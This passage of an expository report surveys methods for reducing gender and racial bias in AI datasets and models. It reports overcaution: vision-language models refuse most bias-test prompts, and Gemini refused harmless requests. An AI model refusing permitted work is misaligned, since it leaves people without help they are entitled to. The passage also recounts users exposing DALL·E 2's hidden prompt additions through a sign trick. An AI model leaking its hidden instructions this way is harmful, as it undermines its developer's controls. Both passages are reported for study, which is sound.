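A developer can try to change the associations a model learns by giving some training examples more weight, adding or removing examples, or collecting new ones. These changes don't affect an existing model until the developer retrains it or trains it further. Training is expensive, so most tests of these methods use fairly small models.

### Rebalancing

In the earlier example of 10,000 captioned pictures, 4,000 showed women and 6,000 showed men. The word "nurse" appeared in 160 captions of women and 40 of men. A developer who wanted equal numbers could count each picture of a woman 1.25 times during training and each picture of a man 0.83 times, which gives the equivalent of 5,000 each. But this would also give the equivalent of 200 "nurse" captions for women and 33 for men, raising women's share from 80% to 86%.

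To remove the association as well, the weight has to depend on both the group and the label:

weight(group, label) = target share of the group × (pictures with the label / pictures of the group with the label)

For female nurses and a target of 50%, this is 0.5 × 200 / 160, or 0.625.

| Pictures | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, "nurse" | 160 | 0.625 | 100 |
| Men, "nurse" | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
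| Women, other captions | 3,840 | 1.28 | 4,900 |
| Men, other captions | 5,960 | 0.82 | 4,900 |

Women and men are now equally common and equally likely to be nurses, but 40 pictures of male nurses have to count as 100. If there were only two such pictures, each would count 50 times, and the model might learn what those two men look like instead of that men can be nurses. The developer could instead discard pictures until the numbers match, but that would remove 22% of this dataset and 60% of its pictures of nurses.

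#### Balanced labels, biased predictions

An early test of balancing the data gave a discouraging result. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used imSitu, the dataset of activities in which Zhao's team had found bias amplification, and COCO, a dataset of everyday objects. They discarded pictures until each activity or object appeared about equally often with men and women, then trained a model to recognise the activities or objects, but not gender.

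To measure the remaining bias, they trained a second model to guess a person's gender from the first model's predictions alone. They also had a model guess gender from the correct labels. Half the people in this test were women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Gender guessed correctly from | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced | COCO, original | COCO, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
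| The correct labels | 68.3% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| The model's predictions | 76.9% | 74.8% | 70.5% | 63.2% |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the model's predictions still revealed a good deal. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features were responsible. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but the cooking pictures often include children, who aren't labelled. The model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

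Balancing also shrank COCO from 22,826 training pictures to 6,156, and the model's average precision at recognising objects fell from 58% to 48%.

The experiment probably makes balancing look less effective than it is. The model that guessed gender from predictions received a detailed score for every activity or object, while the one that used the correct labels received only a yes or no for each. Some of the gap between the two rows may come from this extra detail. The researchers also started from a model already trained on ImageNet, which they had not balanced, so the model could have learned gender associations there. In COCO, balancing reduced how much the predictions revealed about gender by about seven percentage points.

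#### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, training more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. Their algorithm looks for a weight q for every example that satisfies two conditions:

|average of q × (s − π)| ≤ ε

|average of q × (s − π) × y| ≤ ε

Here s is 1 if the example shows a member of the group and 0 if not, π is the group's target share, y is 1 if a label such as "nurse" applies, and ε is a small tolerance. The first condition makes the group's overall share match the target, and the second does the same among examples with the label. The weights in the nurse example satisfy both. With many groups and labels, the conditions can conflict, so the algorithm allows small violations while keeping the weights as even as possible. The team used the weights to decide which examples to drop, and kept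 about 90% of the data.

They compared two versions of the balanced data. One broke the link between perceived gender and occupations. The other also broke the link between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases, because a model might still associate pilots with men if cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears mostly with men. The second version addresses the problem of the children in the kitchen, but only for features that someone thinks to list.

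Balancing the data reduced both CLIP's default preference for one gender and its association of gender with occupations. To test the default preference, the team had it label 8,000 random ImageNet pictures, few of which show people, as "man" or "woman". This preference depended mainly on the last data the model saw, so using balanced data for only the final 10% of training largely corrected it. The association with occupations weakened only gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data, so a developer who wants to weaken job stereotypes should balance the data from the start. The longer list of features helped with the default preference but made the occupation results worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

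The models also became better at classifying pictures and worse at matching pictures to captions. The algorithm had mostly dropped examples with people in them, which matter more for matching than for classifying. The decline in matching disappeared when the team used SigLIP, a newer design, and first discarded pairs whose pictures and captions matched poorly.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed SigLIP a random picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given job. For the most biased occupation, balancing the training data reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes. These are reductions of 12% to 28%. With a gap of 30 points, the model still chooses one gender 65% of the time. The researchers conclude that balancing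 helps but is not enough by itself.

They tested only perceived gender in models like CLIP, so the effect on racial bias and on image generators is unknown. Other teams could now try rebalancing LAION-400M, an open dataset, using the gender and race labels that Girrbach and colleagues made for it. Rebalancing seems more promising than choosing among ordinary web datasets, since models trained on 25 such datasets had similar stereotype scores.

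### Adding a swapped copy

Instead of reweighting, a developer can add the missing examples. In counterfactual augmentation, a program copies each sentence that mentions a group and changes only the group. For "The nurse said she was tired", it adds "The nurse said he was tired". If a corpus has 80 such sentences with "she" and 20 with "he", it will then have 100 of each. This keeps all the original sentences, but the corpus can double in size, which makes training more expensive.

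Swapping gendered words automatically is difficult. "Her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and the program also has to change names consistently. Some swaps create false statements, such as that a man gave birth or was the first woman in space. If the program skips those sentences, their gender associations stay in the data. It will also miss gender clues that are not on its word list. For example, a corpus can describe nurses' dresses without using a pronoun, and the model may still connect dresses with women.

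Racial bias is harder to reduce this way because few words can be exchanged so neatly. Replacing "Black" with "white" in a history of slavery would produce nonsense. Swapping words also changes who a text is about but not how it is written, so changing the names in sentences about white people won't add African American Language (AAL) to a corpus that contains hardly any.

For pictures, the developer can ask an image generator to draw the same scene, such as a mechanic at work, once with a man and once with a woman. But the generator may have its own biases. If it makes the female mechanic younger or gives her less clothing, the new pictures will remove one stereotype and add another. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave augmentation to future research, so their experiments do not compare it with balancing.

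### Cleaning up ImageNet and LAION-5B

Some material, such as a slur used as a label, should not be in an image dataset in any proportion. ImageNet's creators addressed this problem by deleting nearly all of its person categories. The 158 categories that Yang and colleagues had recommended keeping contained 133,697 pictures, about 11% of the original pictures of people.

Deleting a label reliably prevents future models from learning it, but the remaining pictures can still be stereotyped. Yang and colleagues note that "mother" mostly shows women holding children, and "beekeeper" mostly shows people with bees. They also trained a classifier on 143 of the categories they had not judged offensive. It was right 64% of the time on categories that are easy to picture and 53% on the others. A developer who relied on low accuracy to find bad categories would have missed "ancient" (a person who lived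 in ancient times), which the classifier got right 89% of the time because most of the pictures showed distinctive old artefacts.

Because the clean-up left the competition categories unchanged, it probably had little effect on models in use. ImageNet (2021) released a version of the competition set with blurred faces to protect people who happened to be in the pictures. Models trained on it were only slightly less accurate.

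#### Removing known abuse material

Researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION's staff could not legally search for it by viewing images, so they used hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file or web address. Child-protection organisations in the United Kingdom and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes of known material, and the Stanford researcher who had reported the problem supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it had already calculated for its dataset and removed 2,236 matching links, according to LAION (2024).

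LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the first, it also removed 65 million pairs (1.1%) that its image classifier rated almost certainly unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. For the second, it lowered the threshold to remove most other sexual material as well, 176 million pairs in all (3%).

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse material because many of the links were probably dead, but the figure covers only material that the organisations knew about in July 2024. The hashes also match only identical files, so they would miss a resized copy of a known picture unless that copy was also on a list. The second version's broader filter may have caught some of the pictures that the hashes missed, but how many is unknown.

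The clean-up was not meant to correct the imbalance between groups, and the audit by Dominguez-Catena's team still found more men than women in the 2024 release. It also did not change models already trained on the old dataset. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible, and the company Runway later took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). This did not remove copies people had already downloaded.

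### Toxic text can be useful to a model

Removing toxic text is less clearly beneficial, because it also deletes harmless writing and can leave a model worse at recognising abuse. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and another corpus, The Pile. In one set of experiments, they scored every document with the toxicity classifier Perspective and removed those above a threshold.

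Removing more toxic text from the training data made the model write less of it. But the model also became worse at identifying toxic text written by others, even after further training on labelled examples. Moderation systems need this ability, so a filter meant to protect women and minorities could weaken the tools that detect abuse against them.

The filtered models also generally did worse at answering ordinary questions. The table shows the average change for models trained on filtered versions of C4, compared with a model trained on the whole corpus.

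| Documents removed | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Part of the decline may come from having less data. That can't explain the last row, where removing the least toxic documents improved the results. The model trained without those documents was also the best at identifying toxic text on every test. One possible reason is that the toxicity score is correlated with other qualities of the text. In The Pile, books scored as the most toxic source but were also among the best written. Leaving out the books reduced toxic output by 6% but made the model worse at answering questions.

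#### Adding 4chan on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for hateful content. The posts made up as much as a quarter of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so any change came from the added posts.

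They thought that a model with few toxic examples doesn't represent toxicity clearly. A model has to store many concepts in limited space, so a rare concept ends up sharing space with unrelated ones, and trying to suppress it disturbs the others. The experiments supported this explanation, as a simple classifier could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal states of a model that had trained on 4chan than from those of a model that had not.

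The researchers then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. These included asking for respectful language in the prompt, training the models further on pairs of better and worse answers, and steering, which shifts a model's internal states away from toxicity as it writes. The table shows the toxicity of the models' responses to prompts from the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100.

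| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Request in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering made both models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the C4 model with strong steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. The benefit of steering began to shrink when more than about 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

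This is good evidence that a cleaner dataset does not always give a cleaner model, but it does not yet tell developers what to do. The models were tiny by current standards, and the best proportion could differ for a large one. Perspective, which often misses implicit hate, scored the outputs, so some of the improvement could be open abuse replaced by politely worded contempt. The method also depends on steering, so if a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without steering and get the more toxic version.

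*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a way to keep the documents but limit what the model learns from parts of them. It estimates how much each token contributes to toxic output, then suppresses the effect of the worst ones during training. In the best cases, output was ten times less toxic than with ordinary training and three times less toxic than with standard methods applied afterwards. A much smaller model can find the harmful tokens, which reduces the computation needed. This method might spare more of the harmless text that word lists discard. That would particularly benefit women, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most harm filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

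### Pictures taken with consent

All these methods start from material that developers took from the web without asking the people in it. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in Nature in 2025, instead uses pictures that participants submitted of themselves. It has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*) from more than 80 countries and areas (Sony AI, *Introducing FHIBE*). Participants stated their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so nobody had to guess these from their appearance.

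Sony required its contractors to pay participants at least their local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw their pictures at any time. Sony then issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one, but this does not undo what someone has already built with the data.

The pictures cost about $308,500 to collect, or $30 each. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 Sony researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 a picture, a dataset the size of LAION-400M would cost over $12 billion. This method could produce good tests and perhaps small training datasets, but it is too expensive to replace the web crawl.

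Despite this care, the dataset is not fully balanced. Sony aimed for similar numbers of people in each of 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but got too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. Participants also had to understand English. In *Fairer Datasets for Advancing Responsible AI Systems*, Jaiswal (2026) plans to build datasets of faces from the Global South and datasets with non-binary gender labels, which could fill some gaps in existing collections.

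FHIBE is for testing models, and its terms forbid using it to train them, except to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, its lead researcher, said Sony did not want anyone to train race or gender classifiers on such detailed labels. The dataset therefore can't correct a model's bias by itself, but developers can use it to find what needs correcting. In Sony's tests, CLIP misgendered people because of their hairstyles. *FHIBE*, an article by the project's lead, reports that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime.

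### Privacy law and the duty to check for bias

A developer can't weight examples by race, or check whether the weights worked, without knowing or guessing people's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from using data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with certain exceptions, such as explicit consent. This ban doesn't cover gender, so European developers can generally measure gender bias more easily than racial bias.

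A developer can ask 2,000 paid participants for consent, but not the hundreds of millions of strangers in a web crawl. Even Sony's project excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of those states' privacy laws. A classifier could guess people's race instead, but this would create a new record of sensitive information about people who never gave it. If a company asks people to volunteer the information, many will decline. Only 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics hiring study had stated their race.

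The EU's AI Act tries to resolve this conflict for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to prevent them. They may use special categories of data for this when strictly necessary, but only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the current rules may differ.

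The deletion rule protects the people in the data but makes later checks harder. If a company deletes its applicants' race data after correcting a model, an auditor who suspects a year later that the correction failed will have to collect it again.

### When a more accurate system does more harm

Some critics object that fixing the data can make a harmful system more effective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that people may use accurate datasets and models "with malicious intent". Suppose a police force uses face recognition to track protesters, and the program recognises 95% of the white men on its list but only 70% of the Black women. Training on more balanced faces might raise the figure for Black women to 95%. The program would be fairer by the usual measures, and the police could track Black women more reliably.

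The objection is strongest when the purpose itself is harmful. It doesn't apply to a phone that fails to recognise its owner, where better data simply help. Face searches for criminal suspects are a harder case. Fewer false matches could spare innocent people from arrest, but police may also use a more accurate program more often.

Sony tried to limit this risk through FHIBE's terms, which forbid using the pictures to test tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition or detecting suspicious behaviour. This stops police suppliers from advertising a good FHIBE score, but it also prevents anyone from using the dataset to show that a police program wrongly matches Black women more often than white men, the kind of evidence critics of face recognition have relied on.

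Police may use a face recognition program even if it makes mistakes, as they did in Detroit, so leaving its training data biased is not a good safeguard. Limits on what police can do with a match, like those in the city's settlement with Robert Williams, apply regardless of how balanced the data are.

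## Reducing bias in a trained model

Changing the training data does not affect a model that has already been trained, but its developer can edit the numbers inside the model, train it further, or alter the requests users send it. These methods cost far less than training a new model. Many of them improve a model's score on some test of bias, but it is much less clear how often they remove the bias itself.

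### Taking gender out of word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found stereotyped analogies in a word embedding trained on news articles, also designed an early method for removing them. They used ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he" to find a gender direction, g. They then took every word that isn't gendered by definition and removed the part of its vector, w, that lay along g:

new w = w − (w · g) g

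The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. This sum also measures how similar two words are. Finally, they rescaled each new vector to a length of 1.

Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for gender (positive for female) and one for the rest of its meaning. The gender direction is then (1, 0). If "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), then "nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0 to "he". Removing the gender part of "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Its similarity to both pronouns is now 0.6.

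If each word had only two numbers, "surgeon" would end up at the same point as "nurse". The real embedding had 300 numbers per word, so the two words could still differ in ways unrelated to gender.

A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that neutral words like "babysit" are equally close to both. However, "grandfather" also has a legal meaning (to grandfather a regulation) that "grandmother" lacks, and the adjustment removes that distinction.

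The method worked well in the team's own tests. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's 150 most gendered analogies to be stereotypes before the method was applied, and 6% afterward. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse". It still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer, and its scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

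### How the removed bias could be recovered

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in the word vectors after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words that were originally most biased, half toward female and half toward male, and had a program sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

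This was possible because removing one direction hardly changes how close most words are to each other. If "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a gender component of 0.3, gender contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of that similarity. Removing the gender component leaves a similarity of (0.5 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.45. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

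Some of the recovered information isn't a stereotype. The most female words in the test included "breastfeeding" and "bra", which should be close to each other in any good embedding. The result for occupations is more troubling, since an occupation's original bias still had a correlation of 0.61 with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours, down from 0.75. Gonen and Goldberg found similar results with a second method, which tries to isolate gender during training.

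A program that screens résumés using such an embedding could still learn to prefer men if the people a company had hired used words from one cluster more than words from the other.

### Dialect and covert prejudice

Post-training can change what a model writes about a group without changing other judgements it makes about the group's members. The best-known evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024). The researchers adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers.

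The team took 2,019 tweets in African American Language (AAL) and translations of them into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They inserted each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" had a probability of 4% after the AAL version and 2% after the standard English version, the model associated laziness with the dialect. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other gave similar results.

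The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly. The table shows the five adjectives the models associated most strongly with each kind of prompt, from an earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

| Model | When the prompt named African Americans | When the prompt contained AAL |
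|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-3, was trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the rating of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5, while the rating for AAL speakers barely changed, from about −1.1 to −1.0. (The Nature version prints the −0.22 without its minus sign, but the negative value fits the reported statistics better.)

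The gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew after training on human feedback because the overt stereotypes improved, while the covert ones showed no significant change. The paper's abstract is therefore accurate in stating that such training can "exacerbate the discrepancy" between the two. However, this finding comes from only one pair of OpenAI models, which may have differed in more than the feedback. A comparison of model sizes found a similar split, with larger models showing weaker overt stereotypes and stronger covert ones.

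#### Jobs and criminal cases

Hofmann's team then tested how 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, made decisions about speakers. The models were less likely to match AAL speakers with jobs in general. The jobs they associated least with AAL, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. The jobs they associated most with AAL included cook, soldier, guard and several in music and comedy. Jobs more strongly linked to AAL tended to have less prestige, but there were many exceptions, as the strength of the link explained about 19% of the variation in prestige.

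In one set of imaginary trials, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, with a tweet by the defendant as the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another set, the defendant had committed murder and the models chose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death in 27.7% of cases for AAL and 22.8% for standard English.

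The overall rates mean little, and the differences between dialects matter more, because no court would decide a case this way and a tweet about a bad dream can't justify any verdict. Hofmann and colleagues also checked whether the models were biased against any nonstandard writing. Appalachian English and text with random errors didn't produce the same stereotypes strongly enough to explain the results.

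Hofmann's team reports that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any ever recorded experimentally among Americans, including in 1933. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the people in those studies chose adjectives for a named group, whereas the models reacted to tweets. People might have chosen harsher adjectives if they had read the same tweets without being told that the study was about race.

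The bias could well come from the training data, since web text includes mockery of AAL as well as the imitations found in C4. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that while developers do filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. They didn't test this by retraining a model with such examples.

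#### A small repeat with newer models

Ullasci and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment in 2026 with three small models, using 15 pairs of sentences and eight tasks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose three adjectives for the writer from a list of six, it included "lazy" for ten of the 15 AAL sentences and three of the standard ones. Some pairs barely differed; in one, the only change was from "doing" to "doin".

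They then tried several ways of reducing the bias without changing the model. Another AI model scored the bias in each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the average score was for AAL than for standard English.

| Method | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Told to be unbiased and ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
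| Told to reason step by step about bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| A second pass criticises the answer, a third revises it | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Instructions helped Claude Haiku considerably. The increases for Llama could be due to chance, because each average comes from only about 120 answers with widely varying scores. Criticism and revision gave the smallest gap for all three models, but this method may have an unfair advantage because it removes whatever an AI critic recognises as biased, and an AI judge then scores the result.

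### Implicit associations in chatbots

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with a test that names the groups openly. GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question in the BBQ test didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

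The team then gave GPT-4 and seven other chatbots a version of the Implicit Association Test that needs no access to a model's embeddings. The prompt contains a list of words and two labels, and the model writes one of the labels after each word. For the labels "girl" and "boy" and a list of school subjects:

bias = (share of the girl's subjects that are humanities) + (share of the boy's subjects that are sciences) − 1

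In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave a girl and a boy seven subjects each. Five of the girl's were humanities and five of the boy's were sciences, so the bias was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. An even split would give zero. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white", which gives the maximum bias of 1.

On average, the models showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. But "black" and "white" are also colours, and in many English phrases black stands for something bad. The bias was weaker when the labels were names of African origin, so the colour meanings may explain part of the most extreme result. A model could also treat the task as a puzzle and use a stereotype because that seems to be the intended way to sort the list.

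Bai and colleagues therefore also tested the models' decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across the tests, the models again showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly, and refused only about 20% of the tasks. The models favoured gay candidates, so not every bias went against the disadvantaged group.

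The tasks forced a choice between two people, as some of the hiring studies did. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference that separate ratings would miss. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites other research in which explicit and implicit bias diverged, and methods for reducing explicit bias did not necessarily affect implicit bias. This is consistent with the finding that ordinary post-training left stereotype scores almost unchanged in small open models.

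### Does a low score mean less bias?

Commercial chatbots usually go through more safety training than open models, and they often score better on tests of bias. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, compared three of each on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. Each post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. The model chose ten times between the stereotyped version and one with the other group in its place:

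score = 2 × |number of stereotyped choices − 5| / 10

The commercial models averaged 0.217 and the open models 0.367. Every commercial model scored lower than every open model in all 12 combinations of language and topic.

But the formula ignores whether a model leans towards the stereotype or away from it. A model that chose the stereotype eight times out of ten would score 0.6, the same as one that chose it twice. Ten coin tosses would score 0.246 on average, so the commercial models' choices were on the whole more evenly split than coin tosses. One possible reason is that they sometimes picked an answer by its position. If each version came first in five of the ten attempts, a model that always picked the first option would score zero. The score also leaves out refusals, and Sun warns that a low score does not certify fairness. The comparison is also between large commercial models, such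 as GPT-4o, and open models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Refusals can make a bias test almost useless. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four tests that ask a model to judge the person in a photograph, such as whether they are a chief executive or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. Three open models also refused between 35% and 94%, so frequent refusals are no longer limited to commercial products.

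Refusing to answer such a question is often right and can prevent serious harm, as the late restrictions on Grok's pictures of real people showed. But a refusal does not indicate how the model would treat the same person in an ordinary conversation.

Hirota's team attached a face to the prompt as if it were the user's photograph, then gave the models a task unrelated to it. The models had to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. The team checked five models for refusals and found none. It then measured how much the results differed between users of different genders and races, on a scale from 0 to 100.

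| Task | 16 open models | 4 commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 29.29 | 18.99 |
| Explanation | 4.71 | 4.49 |
| Exam questions | 1.66 | 0.90 |

The commercial models' advantage in stories therefore can't be due to refusals. These models were still biased. GPT-4o, for example, was more likely to write about a mechanic for a man and a nurse for a woman, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give white users more difficult explanations of physics terms. Chance may account for part of each score, because a job that appears in only four stories will split three to one about half the time even if the model is unbiased.

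Safety training alone doesn't explain which models did well. Google's open Gemma 3 models had such training, but the 12-billion-parameter version had one of the highest scores for gender bias in stories. Hirota and colleagues suggest that commercial developers benefit from monitoring their models and correcting them repeatedly after release. They couldn't test this, because the companies disclose too little about what they do.

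Tests can also exaggerate bias. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models whether people in photographs had each of 100 character traits, such as being loyal or snobbish. They worded each question in five ways, and the wording changed the answers. All five models scored at least 98 out of 100 for bias. But the score counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings produces a statistically significant difference between groups, however small. If the five results were independent, an unbiased model would be counted as biased on about 23 of the 100 traits by chance. The models probably are biased, but the score doesn't measure how large the differences between groups are.

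### Editing a model's internal representations

Researchers can apply something like the projection method to a modern language model while it is working. As the model reads a résumé, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. To find a gender direction, d, researchers run the model on many prompts that differ only in the person's gender and take the difference between the average lists for women and men. They then edit h whenever the model is in use:

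new h = h − (h · d) d + m d

Here d has a length of 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of h · d. If the average is 3 for résumés with women's names and 1 for those with men's, the edit sets the value to 2 for every résumé. Setting it to zero would also give both groups the same value, but that value could be one that rarely occurred in training.

Karvonen and Marks used this kind of edit in their hiring experiments, where an instruction not to discriminate had failed. Editing the directions for race and gender reduced the differences in interview rates from as much as 12% to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, with little effect on the models' general performance. The edit also worked on prompts unlike the simple artificial examples they had used to find the directions.

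Gonen and Goldberg's criticism applies here too, since a person's gender may still be recoverable from other parts of h. It matters less here because Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions directly. An employer needs the model to treat Mary and John alike, but can accept some trace of gender inside it. The employer would still have to test whether other clues, such as a women's sports team or a sentence in AAL, affect its decisions, because an edit designed around names might miss them.

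Other internal edits have been less successful, such as D'Souza's attempt to switch off the neurons linked to stereotypes. It is also hard to predict where an edit will work. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each layer of a model affected its answers about the gender of workers in photographs, then edited six of the layers to see how much the bias fell. The correlation between a layer's effect on the answers and the drop in bias was only 0.33, and editing the layer with the second-largest effect barely reduced the bias. Six layers are too few for a precise correlation, but a developer clearly has to test the edit itself.

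These methods also require access to the model's internal numbers. An employer who uses a commercial chatbot over the internet can only change the prompt or ask the developer to make the edit.

### Diversity by prompt, and Google's Gemini

Developers of image generators can reduce some biases without changing the model. When users ask for "a doctor", a program can add words such as "Black" or "female" to some of the requests before the generator receives them. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its generator DALL·E 2 would produce more diverse people when a prompt didn't specify race or gender. Users worked out how it did this by asking for a person holding a sign that says something, without stating what. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", presumably because the system had added those words to the end of the prompt.

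Adding gender and race words to prompts can correct the mix of people across many pictures, even if the generator would draw a white man nearly every time by default. It can't correct other stereotypes, such as showing women in less clothing than men. The added words could make some pictures worse if the generator associates "Latina" with pornography.

Tuning an image generator to show a range of people can also fail when a request implies a particular group without naming it. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot shared pictures it had made of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, and of America's founding fathers as people of colour. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where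 a range was clearly inappropriate. He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Google began to restore the feature that August with a newer generator.

The pictures were wrong for a different reason than a set of pictures showing only white male doctors. A developer can reasonably aim for variety in pictures of imaginary doctors, because no fact determines what they look like, but the signers of the Declaration of Independence were real people. A system that handles both kinds of request has to tell them apart, and many requests fall in between. A user who asks for "a surgeon in London in 1950", for example, may want historical accuracy or just an old-fashioned picture.

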